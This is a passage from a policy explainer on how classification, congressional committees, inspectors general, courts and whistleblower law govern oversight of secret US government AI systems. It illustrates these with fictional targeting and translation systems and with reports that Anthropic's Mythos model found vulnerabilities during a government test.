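Twelve days later, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a narrower account, which appears in KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together, and that the model had found certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours. That didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

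Finding a flaw in a system is much easier than exploiting it and getting past the remaining defenses to what they protect. Constantin (2026) stresses this difference in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* and notes that the AP's account rests on one official. The official who told *The Economist*'s defense editor that Warner had misunderstood Rudd also spoke anonymously. Defense One doesn't say whether it was the same person, so both corrections may come from a single source.

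The public can reasonably infer that the test took place, because Warner and at least one official described it. It can also infer that Mythos found real weaknesses, because even the narrower account includes them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had already reported in April that the NSA was using Mythos, citing two sources.

None of this shows whether Warner's remark was classified. At least three explanations fit:

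- Rudd gave Warner the information in an unclassified form.
- Rudd gave Warner classified information, and Warner repeated some of it.
- Warner misunderstood, so the sentence he spoke didn't match any classified fact, although the real test results may be classified.

The leaked information could plausibly be classified because it concerns the weaknesses of government systems, one of the eight categories that officials can classify. A list of the systems and their flaws would almost certainly qualify. It is much less certain that a one-sentence claim naming no system would, because an enemy would learn from it that the networks had weaknesses, but not where to look.

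The later events don't help much in showing which explanation is right. The NSA might have declined to comment under any of the three. Officials often speak anonymously about unclassified matters that they aren't authorized to discuss, so the official's anonymity doesn't prove that the subject was classified. The correction could itself have been a leak, because an official can disclose classified information to correct a misleading impression. If the government takes no action against Warner, that won't prove that the information was unclassified, since the Constitution protects what members say in Congress.

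To find out whether the remark revealed classified information, someone would need to know what Rudd told Warner, whether Rudd described it as classified, and what the relevant classification guide said about the test. Without that information, it is safest to call the remark an unconfirmed description of a test on classified systems, because "leaked classified information" assumes that what it revealed was classified.

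### When a company's secret leaks

A leak can also reveal an AI capability that was secret but never classified. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos from the start, but unauthorized users reached it through an outside contractor, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database. The summary describes access to the model, not theft of its weights.

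The NSA's use of Mythos didn't make the model classified, because the government didn't own or control it. If someone uses a company's model without permission or takes its confidential files, the company may be able to sue under trade secret or computer crime laws, and prosecutors may be able to bring charges. Neither a lawsuit nor a prosecution would require a classification review.

Suppose an employee of Alder, the fictional AI company, leaks a memo about the company's discovery that JUNIPER can take over pump controllers on Navy ships. The memo isn't classified, but a Secret Navy report contains the same finding and a list of affected ships. The headline "Secret AI can cripple warships" would be accurate in the everyday sense of "secret", but it would mislead readers about what had leaked. If the article included the list of ships, some of its information probably came from the Navy.

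The same uncertainty affects press reports on the AI labs' cryptography research, which may combine the companies' own findings with what the NSA told them.

Alder's memo probably isn't national defense information either, because courts have usually asked whether the government was guarding the information, and here only a company was guarding it. But the text of the Espionage Act doesn't require the government to own the information. If Alder had agreed to keep the finding secret while the Navy fixed its ships, a prosecutor could argue that the government was guarding it through Alder. No court appears to have decided such a case about an AI model.

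## What can Congress, inspectors general and courts see?

Members of Congress don't need clearances to be eligible to read any classified information. Their office makes them eligible, as it does for the president and federal judges. But agencies and committee chairs usually decide which members need to see a particular secret, so a senator may never hear of TAMARACK, the invented system that recognizes voices in intercepted calls.

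### Members and their aides

House members must swear, once per Congress, not to disclose classified information except as the House allows, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026). Senators take no such oath. Aides in both chambers need a clearance and must sign a nondisclosure agreement. A representative or senator may normally have only two cleared personal aides, although senators on a few committees, such as Armed Services, get a third.

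In the House, personal aides can't have access to SCI, even if they also work for a committee. A representative who learned TAMARACK's error rate would have to make sense of it without their own staff. Committee aides could help, but they answer mainly to the committee's chair or to the ranking member, who leads its minority members. The Senate relaxed its own limit in 2021 so that each senator could have one aide cleared for SCI.

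House aides can't get interim clearances either. A machine-learning researcher who joined a House office for a one-year fellowship could easily spend five months waiting for a Top Secret clearance, and still couldn't see SCI after getting it.

Congress made most of these rules itself. Golan Rodgers, a former House subcommittee chief of staff, argues in a memo for NPEC, a think tank on nuclear proliferation, that Congress has weakened its own oversight by limiting what members and staff can see. Defenders of the limits usually say that clearing more aides would create more possible leaks.

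### The intelligence committees and the eight leaders

The president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including illegal ones and significant failures. But each agency decides which of its activities are significant enough to report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023). The agency then generally has 14 days to notify the committees.

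Agencies are supposed to report new collection techniques that depart significantly from earlier practice. The first use of TAMARACK would probably qualify. A later update that doubled its error rate might not qualify unless the agency considered the increase a significant failure.

It's less clear whether the law covers the NSA's tests of new commercial models, because testing an American company's product isn't obviously an intelligence activity. Senator Warner's account of Mythos suggests that the NSA's director told at least one committee leader about one such test.

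The president can tell even fewer people about a covert action, which is an operation meant to influence events abroad without revealing the American role. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may notify only the "Gang of Eight":

- the speaker and minority leader of the House;
- the majority and minority leaders of the Senate;
- the top member of each party on the two intelligence committees.

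After 180 days, the president must either give access to the rest of the two committees or explain why access must remain limited. For other sensitive intelligence activities, agencies sometimes brief only the four committee leaders. No law provides for this smaller group, but the committees have reportedly accepted the practice.

Ordinary military operations are exempt from the covert action rules, even if the military keeps its part in them secret. If commanders use AI to choose targets in an acknowledged war, the armed services and appropriations committees are mainly responsible for overseeing that use. The same AI tool could therefore come under different committees depending on whether a CIA officer or an Air Force officer is using it.

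Other members of Congress can ask the committees for access. The House Intelligence Committee's chair, after consulting the ranking member, can let the member see all or part of the material, provide a briefing, or refuse the request. The chair can also forbid the member to take notes or bring an aide. The House Armed Services Committee has more generous rules, which give access to any House member who asks and has a need-to-know.

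The committees have power over the programs they see because they help decide the budgets, but they exercise much of that power in secret. The government disclosed that it requested $81.9 billion for its main intelligence budget in fiscal year 2026, but the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) leaves nearly all the detail to a classified annex. If the committee found TAMARACK inaccurate and cut its funding, the public probably wouldn't find out.

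### The reporting law for special access programs

Pentagon special access programs have their own reporting law, Section 119 of Title 10 (*Armed Forces*) of the U.S. Code. It requires reports to the "defense committees", which are the armed services committees, the appropriations committees and the defense appropriations subcommittees of both chambers.

| Event | What the Pentagon must send |
|---|---|
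| A new program | Notice, at least 30 days before the program starts |
| Each February | A justification and cost estimate for each new program, and a list of similar programs and technologies |
| Each March | A brief description, major milestones and costs for every program |
| A planned change in classification | A description and the reasons, normally 14 days ahead |

The annual reports may no longer be required. According to a note in the U.S. Code, a 2016 law ended the requirement for both on December 31, 2021. Unless Congress has revived that requirement, the 30-day notice is now the main guarantee that the committees will hear about a new program.

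Four days before that requirement ended, Congress added a broader protection. Under the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*, neither the defense secretary nor the director of national intelligence may limit the defense committees' access to any classified program within their jurisdiction, but the committees have to know what to ask for.

Since 2016, the same section has closed a loophole by requiring the Pentagon to give the committees similar notice of programs protected by "alternative compensatory control measures". These measures also restrict a program to a list of people, but are less elaborate than a special access program.

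For a waived program, the defense secretary can leave information out of the reports if including it would harm national security, but must instead give it to the chair and ranking member of each defense committee. Counting the subcommittees, that makes twelve positions, and fewer people if someone holds two of them. This group is different from the Gang of Eight and may share no members with it.

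The waiver applies to the reports but not to the 30-day notice. Read literally, the law therefore requires the Pentagon to notify the full committees of a new program even if it waives everything else. But the law doesn't specify what the notice must contain, so it could be little more than a code name.

### What members can say in public

Members of Congress who learn a secret often can't correct a false public statement about it. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, at an open hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was false but did not say so publicly. The public found out three months later from Edward Snowden's leaks.

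Wyden could probably have contradicted Clapper on the spot without risking prosecution. Under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, members may not be "questioned in any other Place" for what they say in Congress. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing and put thousands of pages into its record. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that the clause protected what Gravel and his aide did at the hearing, but not their arrangement with a private company to publish the papers.

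Warner spoke about Mythos at a Senate hearing, so the clause would cover his remark even if it revealed classified information. It wouldn't cover the same remark in a television interview. Congress can still punish its own members for remarks the clause covers. The ethics committees can investigate leaks of intelligence, and either chamber can censure a member or, by a two-thirds vote, expel one. Agencies may also become less willing to share secrets with a member who leaks.

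Both chambers also have formal procedures for publishing secrets against the president's wishes. Point of Order (2014), a blog on congressional law, explains the Senate's:

1. The Intelligence Committee votes that disclosure would serve the public interest.
2. It consults the majority and minority leaders, then notifies the president.
3. The president has five days to object. The objection must be personal and in writing, and must certify that the threat to the nation outweighs any public interest in disclosure.
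4. If the president doesn't object, the committee can publish.
5. If the president does, the committee can ask the full Senate to decide.

As of 2014, the full Senate had apparently never voted to release anything this way. The House has a similar procedure. If its intelligence committee wants to publish something and the president personally objects, the committee can ask the full House to debate the matter in a secret session, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Secret Sessions of the House and Senate* (2011). In 2018 the committee used the procedure to release a Republican memo criticizing the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. President Trump supported the release, so the House did not have to vote.

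Members of Congress have also tried to publish secrets by resolution. A House resolution introduced in June 2016 cited the Speech or Debate Clause and would have ordered the intelligence committee's leaders to publish 28 classified pages from an inquiry into the September 11 attacks. The House sent it to the Rules Committee (LegiList, *HRES 779*, 2016). The Obama administration declassified most of the text a month later, after years of public pressure.

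### Inspectors general

An inspector general is an agency's internal watchdog, with a legal right to the agency's records and the power to subpoena documents from contractors. Inspectors general can look at details that Congress would rarely request, such as the test logs of one AI system. They can recommend changes but can't order them, and their reports on classified programs are usually at least partly classified.

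An agency head can stop some inspector general inquiries. The defense secretary can block an audit or investigation that involves sensitive operational plans, intelligence or certain other secrets when necessary to protect national security. The inspector general must report the block to Congress within 30 days, and the secretary then has another 30 days to explain it. The CIA's director has a similar power and must give the intelligence committees reasons within seven days. An agency therefore can't lawfully use this power without some members of Congress finding out.

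An agency can also obstruct an inquiry less formally. In the Signal case, the Pentagon's inspector general couldn't get Hegseth's phone. Presidents can remove inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump fired about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the firings unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

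In 2022, the Pentagon's inspector general published an evaluation of Project Maven, the AI program behind the targeting platform that the military later used in Iran. The evaluation covered how officials managed the contracts, so it didn't show whether the software picked the right targets.

### The GAO and the privacy board

The GAO, Congress's audit office, has many cleared staff. It can sue an agency that withholds records, but not for records of foreign intelligence activities that the president has exempted. Intelligence agencies are supposed to cooperate with it on other matters, but they have often argued that only the intelligence committees should oversee their most sensitive work. The GAO mostly investigates what committees ask it to investigate, so it's unlikely to examine a program that no committee has mentioned.

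In November 2026, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee considered Eric Ueland for comptroller general, the head of the GAO (*Nominations*, 2026). Ueland had worked in Trump's budget office. The comptroller general serves for 15 years.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board checks whether counterterrorism programs respect Americans' rights. Its members can read classified records about surveillance, and its reports have exposed violations. But only one of its five seats is filled, by the Republican Beth Williams, and it needs three members to conduct oversight business, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

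Trump removed the board's three Democrats in January 2025. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued and won in May 2025. Trump had nominated both men in 2018 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). That July, the D.C. Circuit put the ruling on hold while the government appealed (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). The appeal was still pending in November 2026, when the Brennan Center, a legal institute, published *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026).

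The board's staff still publish reports. In April 2026 they largely praised a major surveillance law, and civil liberties groups dismissed the result as the view of one hostile member. PCLOB's *Events and Press* page lists a later staff report that found the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigor. The staff can evidently still criticize an agency, but the board has no independent majority to decide what they investigate next.

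### Courts

Federal judges don't need clearances, although their clerks do. A judge can order the government to hand over evidence but can't start an inquiry, so a court learns about a secret AI program only if someone brings a case.

In a civil case, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps out evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The head of the department must personally review the matter and claim the privilege. The judge may read the evidence in private, but doesn't always do so.

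The leading precedent is *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). An Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948 during a test of secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. About fifty years later, a daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report. It described an engine fire and missing heat shields and said very little about the secret equipment. An appeals court still refused to reopen the case in 2005, reasoning that even ordinary details of the aircraft might have been sensitive in 1953.

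The privilege can also affect AI contractors. The Navy canceled the A-12 stealth aircraft in 1991 because it was late. Its builders argued that they had needed stealth know-how from other secret programs and that the government had withheld it. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court held that no court could try that claim fairly without exposing secrets, so neither side could recover money from the other. An AI company whose model failed because the military withheld compartmented test data could face the same result.

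In criminal cases, the government can't convict someone with evidence it won't show the jury. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, the defense must say in advance which classified information it wants to use, and the judge decides in a closed hearing which of it is relevant. Prosecutors may offer a summary or an agreed statement of fact instead. If the judge finds the substitute unfair and the attorney general still refuses to disclose the original, the judge can dismiss the charges. The defendant's lawyers normally need clearances, and may see documents they can't discuss with their client.

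Anyone can sue for records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act's first exemption lets agencies withhold properly classified information. Judges can inspect the withheld records, but they usually defer to an agency's sworn explanation of the harm that disclosure would cause. A 1959 law also lets the NSA withhold information about its activities even if it is unclassified. The NSA might use this law to withhold an AI company's test score, or parts of the White House's unclassified testing framework.

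Courts are even less likely to review a military strike. In 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that American missiles had destroyed in 1998. It held that judges can't second-guess a president's decision to attack a foreign target. Courts would probably dismiss a suit by relatives of people killed abroad because of an AI error on the same grounds.

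### A serious fault in a waived program

Suppose the Army has a fictional AI system called SORREL, which finds enemy command posts from their radio signals and recommends them as targets. SORREL is a waived special access program. In a secret test, it labels 9 of 40 field ambulances as command posts because a busy ambulance uses its radio in much the same way. The program manager believes a software update will fix this in six months, but a regional command is already using SORREL.

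| Overseer | Do they know about SORREL? | How might they learn of the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of the defense committees | Yes | The Pentagon volunteers it, or they ask about testing |
| Other members of those committees | Perhaps its code name | A leader persuades the Pentagon to admit them |
| Gang of Eight | Not through this law | The Pentagon chooses to tell them |
| The other members of Congress | No | A leak |
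| Pentagon inspector general | Probably, through a few cleared staff | A complaint or an audit, unless the secretary blocks it |
| GAO | Only if a committee leader arranges an audit | The audit covers testing |
| Privacy board | No | A leak |
| Courts | No | A lawsuit or prosecution that involves SORREL |

None of these people would necessarily learn about the ambulances. Section 119 requires the Pentagon to report costs, milestones and a brief description of the program, but not faults. The manager could truthfully tell the committee leaders that SORREL had "completed its spring test" and that an update was on schedule.

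Intelligence agencies have a somewhat stricter duty because they must report significant failures. But nine mislabeled ambulances in a test might not count as a significant failure until SORREL caused a real attack.

Suppose a committee chair asks how often SORREL is wrong and gets an honest answer. She can question the program manager in a closed session, ask the inspector general to investigate, or try to withhold money until the Army fixes the fault. Congress used the last method in December 2025, when it withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon gave lawmakers unedited video of its strikes on boats. But to withhold money from SORREL, she would need votes from colleagues who aren't allowed to know what it is and would have to trust her.

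### The Budd and Khanna letters

In 2026, two lawmakers wrote publicly to the administration about the reported halt to test reports from CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote on June 26 to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He asked them to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible".

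Budd supported the administration's security aims and did not ask it to declassify the new hacking benchmark. He argued that open results help other researchers, and that CAISI had warned American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Although he sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee, his letter cited the *Wall Street Journal* as its source for the halt. He may also have been briefed, since a public letter can cite only public information.

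On August 13, Representative Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, sent sharper questions to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In the letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Khanna asked for the specific reasons for three reported events:

- the departures of two CAISI leaders, Collin Burns after four days and Chris Fall after three months;
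- the removal of documents about CAISI's testing agreements with AI companies;
- the blocking of its reports on models.

Khanna also asked whether CAISI would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. The administration's AI plan had told CAISI to do this, but CAISI's latest evaluations reportedly left it out. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart had released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The assessment found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. This gave Budd some of what he had asked for, though his letter may not have been the reason.

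Khanna set a deadline of September 1, but neither letter legally obliged anyone to answer. A committee can issue a subpoena, but a single senator can't, and a ranking member needs help from the majority. The letters were also mostly about unclassified work. If members must write public letters to find out why a civilian office stopped publishing, they will probably find it harder to learn how the NSA scores a model.

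### Laws that require reports on military AI

Congress has used its annual defense bills to require some information about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Under the bill for fiscal year 2024, the Pentagon must tell the defense committees when it changes its main policy on these weapons. The 2025 bill requires a yearly report, through 2029, on which of these weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed. The 2026 bill also requires notice when officials waive the policy's review requirements.

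SORREL could easily fall outside these laws. It recommends targets to a person who then decides whether to attack, so the Army could say it isn't an autonomous weapon. The same is true of Maven as the Pentagon describes it. A report on autonomous weapons might therefore omit the AI tools that influence the most strikes.

The 2026 bill also created a Pentagon steering committee on the future of AI, including systems that might match or exceed human abilities. The committee must report to Congress by January 31, 2027. Lawmakers should learn more about the Pentagon's plans from the report, but it isn't a way of reporting faults in systems already in use. A law could address that by requiring the Pentagon to report any test in which a targeting system exceeded a set error rate, whether or not a human approves each strike.

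### Access without expertise

Overseers who are allowed to see a secret may not be able to judge it. In 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney after attending a briefing for a few congressional leaders on a secret NSA surveillance program. He said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney". He felt unable to evaluate the program because he couldn't consult his staff or a lawyer. He kept a sealed copy of the letter to prove that he had raised concerns.

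AI makes this problem worse. A committee leader who is told that SORREL is "94 percent accurate" would need to know what the test included. If the test used 1,000 vehicles and only 40 were ambulances, SORREL could mislabel every ambulance and still be right 96 percent of the time. A statistician would ask about this immediately, but the Pentagon might not give a statistician access to the program.

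Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The GAO has built up a science and technology team since 2019, but its experts also need access to the program. The privacy board lost one of its few technical experts when Trump removed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing of major weapons to 46 people, roughly half its previous size. That office sends test results to Congress, so the cut could leave lawmakers with less evidence about AI weapons, even if their legal right to see it hasn't changed.

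## What can a cleared employee who sees a problem do?

A cleared employee who finds that a classified AI system is unsafe, unlawful or falsely described can lawfully tell a supervisor, an inspector general or, for intelligence work, the congressional intelligence committees. If she thinks the facts shouldn't be secret, she can also challenge their classification. But anyone who hears the details must be allowed to know them, so a contractor's engineer may be free to tell a government investigator but not her own boss.

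### Who may hear the complaint

| Route | Who can hear the details | If that person isn't in the compartment |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | A supervisor with the right clearance and a need-to-know | She can go to a more senior official who is in it |
| Inspector general | Cleared investigators | They must get access first, which can take time |
| Intelligence committees | Members, and aides with clearances | She needs official instructions for contacting the committees securely |
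| Classification challenge | An impartial official or panel | The agency probably has to admit a reviewer or find one who already has access |

Telling a supervisor is usually the quickest route, but even a senior one may lack access. The head of the language division in the invented intelligence agency isn't in the TAMARACK compartment, so her two employees who work on TAMARACK can't tell her that it confuses brothers' voices. They can tell the official who runs TAMARACK. The law protects reports to supervisors all the way up to the head of the agency, according to *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024), a history from the Congressional Research Service.

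Employees and contractors of any intelligence agency can also go to Christopher Fox, the inspector general for the whole intelligence community. By law, agencies can't deny his office access to information solely because it is compartmented. But Fox (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, told the House Intelligence Committee in June that agencies control their own records and often stall. When he looked into one complaint that January, another inspector general's office said it knew of no relevant documents, although it had begun its own review of the matter eight days earlier. Fox was asking Congress for more power, so he had a reason to stress such cases.

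### Urgent concerns

Congress created a special route in 1998 for "urgent concerns" about intelligence activities. These include serious problems, violations of law, false statements to Congress and reprisals against people who report them. Disagreements about public policy don't count. DeVine describes the main steps:

1. The employee or contractor reports the concern to an inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible and, if so, send it to the head of the agency.
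3. The head of the agency has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, the employee can contact the committees directly, but must first give notice and get security instructions from the head of the agency.

Suppose the agency tells the committees that TAMARACK is 98 percent accurate, and an engineer has test results showing 80 percent. If officials knew the true figure, the claim is a false statement to Congress and qualifies as an urgent concern. If they reported 80 percent and she thinks it is too low, they could call her objection a policy disagreement. An engineer on SORREL, the Army's targeting system, might not be able to use the urgent-concern route, because SORREL may not count as an intelligence activity, but she could still go to the Pentagon's inspector general.

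Few people use the route. Fox's office received 52 urgent concern complaints in five fiscal years.

### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

One complaint from 2025 took more than eight months to reach Congress. In it, an intelligence employee alleged that Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, had restricted a highly classified report for political reasons, and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime.

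The employee's lawyers give their account in Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026). The employee first submitted a single page with no compartmented information, because it wasn't clear who would read it. Investigators then asked for the underlying evidence. In June 2025 the acting inspector general found that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but couldn't tell whether they were credible. Days later she found that the first allegation didn't appear credible.

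The employee could therefore go to Congress directly, and asked for security instructions on June 6. These had to come from Gabbard, whom the complaint accused. The inspector general's office asked her lawyers about them at least once a month, but the employee still had none the following February.

Gabbard blamed the employee for putting highly sensitive intelligence in the complaint, which meant it had to stay in a safe, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*. Senator Mark Warner told the AP that the law required the complaint to reach Congress within 21 days, but that figure combines the deadlines for complaints that an inspector general finds credible. The law sets no deadline for security instructions, as the employee's lawyers conceded.

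In February 2026, Fox hand-delivered the complaint to the Gang of Eight, who could read it but not take notes. The Republican chairs of both intelligence committees dismissed it as political. Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the committees' top Democrats, then asked for the report behind it, but Gabbard's office refused, citing executive privilege. The two Democrats protested in a letter (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

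Most complaints should move faster than this one, which involved a report that Fox called the most sensitive his office had ever received with an urgent concern. But the facts that make an AI complaint serious, such as which targets a faulty system chose, may also be the most restricted.

### Challenging a classification

Suppose a LARKSPUR engineer thinks the software's detection rate in haze should be unclassified, so that uncleared colleagues can help improve it. Under Executive Order 13526, she can challenge the classification in writing, and she only has to ask why the figure is classified. A contractor normally sends the challenge to the agency that awarded the contract.

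The agency should answer an employee's classification challenge within 60 days. If it hasn't answered after 120 days, she can go to the interagency appeals panel, which has a long backlog. The information stays classified in the meantime. If she wins, more people can work on the problem, but nobody has to fix it. A challenge is therefore better suited to correcting the classification of an error rate than to dealing with an urgent danger.

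### Protection from reprisal

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gave whistleblowers a procedure for reporting concerns to Congress but no specific protection from reprisal. President Obama added some protection in 2012, and Congress put it into law in 2014. Contractors' employees were not covered until 2018, more than four years after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, cited the lack of protection as a reason for leaking.

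Agencies and contractors may not fire, demote or threaten someone for making a lawful report, and officials may not revoke a clearance in retaliation. However, an agency can defend a personnel or clearance decision by showing that it would probably have made the same decision without the report.

Enforcement of whistleblower protections is weak. An employee who loses an agency's internal review can ask for a panel of three inspectors general, but the head of the agency can reject any remedy the panel recommends. The law doesn't let the employee sue over a retaliatory clearance decision. *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, by the watchdog group POGO, calls protections without independent enforcement "toothless".

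A stronger law, Section 4701 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, protects contractors on ordinary military work. If the Pentagon denies them relief or takes too long, they can sue their employer in federal court. LARKSPUR's engineer could use this law because she works for an Air Force contractor. A contractor on TAMARACK probably couldn't, since the law excludes intelligence work.

### Losing a clearance

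Suspending someone's clearance can be an effective reprisal. An employer can report a security concern about an engineer, and if the government suspends her access, she can no longer do her job. Her employer can then say it fired her for lacking a clearance, and a court may refuse to examine why she lost it.

The main precedent is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a naval facility after the Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals couldn't review the merits of the denial, reasoning that outsiders can't reliably second-guess a prediction about whether someone will keep secrets. The board could still check whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed the required procedures.

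Lower courts have extended *Egan* well beyond that board. In *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland* (2024), an FBI employee who lost his clearance after failing three polygraph tests alleged discrimination and retaliation for protected speech. The appeals court held that it couldn't review even his constitutional claims. Jenner & Block's *Fifth Circuit Panel Holds It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction* describes a similar result for a contractor's employee who said that his employer had retaliated against him for whistleblowing. A dissenting judge warned that the ruling would "essentially immunize government contractors" whenever an employee lost a clearance.

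Courts are more willing to review how officials made a clearance decision than whether they judged the person correctly. In March 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented the whistleblower behind Trump's first impeachment, and they did so without assessing Zaid individually. In *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), a judge on the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Zaid at a preliminary stage because he was challenging the lack of any normal process, not a judgment about his trustworthiness. An agency that follows the usual steps may therefore be harder to challenge, even if its real motive is the same.

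The government appealed. At a hearing in May 2026, its lawyer argued that courts can't review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, even if the reason is the person's race or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*.

The case also affects intelligence whistleblowers, because they can't discuss classified details with a lawyer who isn't authorized to hear them. Zaid is one of the lawyers for the employee who complained about Gabbard.

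*Egan* doesn't protect every security decision by a contractor. In April 2026, another appeals court upheld a jury verdict for a guard at a nuclear contractor, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. The contractor had fired him after revoking his fitness-for-duty certification, which the court distinguished from a clearance. An engineer whose company removes her from an AI project without revoking her clearance may likewise have a better chance in court.

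### Publishing and going to the press

People who have had access to SCI must submit writing about that work for prepublication review. The standard agreement gives the agency 30 working days to respond. A former TAMARACK engineer could publish an article about voice recognition errors after this review, but reviewers would remove anything classified.

Skipping prepublication review is risky even if the text reveals no secrets. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he published without review, although the government didn't claim in the case that the book contained classified information.

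Whistleblower laws don't protect someone who gives classified information to a reporter. Prosecutors can charge the person under the Espionage Act, and courts have generally not let defendants argue that a leak served the public. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst who leaked documents about drone strikes, was sentenced to 45 months in prison in 2021.

The government may also search reporters' records to find their sources. In November 2026, an appeals court blocked access to a large set of journalists' LinkedIn records in a leak investigation, calling the search "overbroad", according to Political Wire's *Appeals Court Hands Trump Setback in Leak Probe* (2026). The ruling protects sources who had nothing to do with that leak, but it doesn't make leaking lawful.

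### AI whistleblower laws

New AI whistleblower laws do little to protect people who work on classified projects. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects AI developers' safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people in their company. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activities.

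New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The act mainly requires safety frameworks and incident reports, and appears to leave whistleblower protection to the state's general labor law. Neither state can authorize anyone to disclose federal secrets.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would protect employees who report AI dangers to Congress, the Justice Department or their employer. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it was still in its first committee as of June 2026, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Even if it became law, employees still couldn't share classified details with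 an uncleared manager.

### An engineer whose company can't hear the problem

Suppose Alder, the fictional AI company, supplies its model JUNIPER to the invented intelligence agency to translate intercepted calls. Alder's engineer at the agency is in the relevant compartment, but her manager and Alder's safety team have no clearances. She finds that JUNIPER sometimes drops the word "not" when speakers switch languages mid-sentence, so "we will not attack" becomes "we will attack". This happens in 7 of 60 test calls. She also learns that the agency's program manager has told superiors that Alder's safety team approved the system, though the team has never tested it on such calls.

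| Person | What she can tell them |
|---|---|
| The agency's program manager | Everything |
| Her manager at Alder | That she has raised a technical concern, if the contract itself isn't secret |
| Alder's safety team | Only what the agency confirms is unclassified |
| The agency's inspector general | Everything, once investigators have access |
| Her own lawyer | Unclassified facts, unless the agency authorizes more |
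| A reporter | Nothing classified |

She should start with the program manager, who can warn analysts and correct the claim about the safety team. She should also ask whether she may describe the fault to Alder without mentioning the calls. If the agency agrees, the safety team can reproduce the fault with public recordings and fix it. She shouldn't decide alone that her description is harmless, because even the pair of languages might reveal whose calls the agency intercepts.

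If the program manager ignores her, she can send the inspector general a short note that asks for a secure meeting and contains no compartmented facts. The mistranslations might qualify as an urgent concern, and her case would be stronger if officials had knowingly repeated the false approval to Congress. If the agency refuses to tell Alder about the fault, she can separately challenge the fault's classification.

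Alder may not fire her for making the report. But if the agency suspended her clearance, Alder could remove her from the project without knowing what she had found. Alder's executives would then have to decide, without knowing about the mistranslations, whether to keep supplying JUNIPER. Alder could reduce this risk by insisting before deployment that the agency clear a member of the company's safety team and admit them to the compartment.

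## How well does restricting access keep secrets, and what errors does it hide?

Restricting access keeps a secret from most outsiders, but it can't stop a spy whose job requires knowing it. It also shuts out people who might have caught a mistake. Both effects are hard to measure, because nobody can count the leaks that compartments prevented, and some of the errors they hid are presumably still hidden. Most of the evidence comes from a few famous cases.

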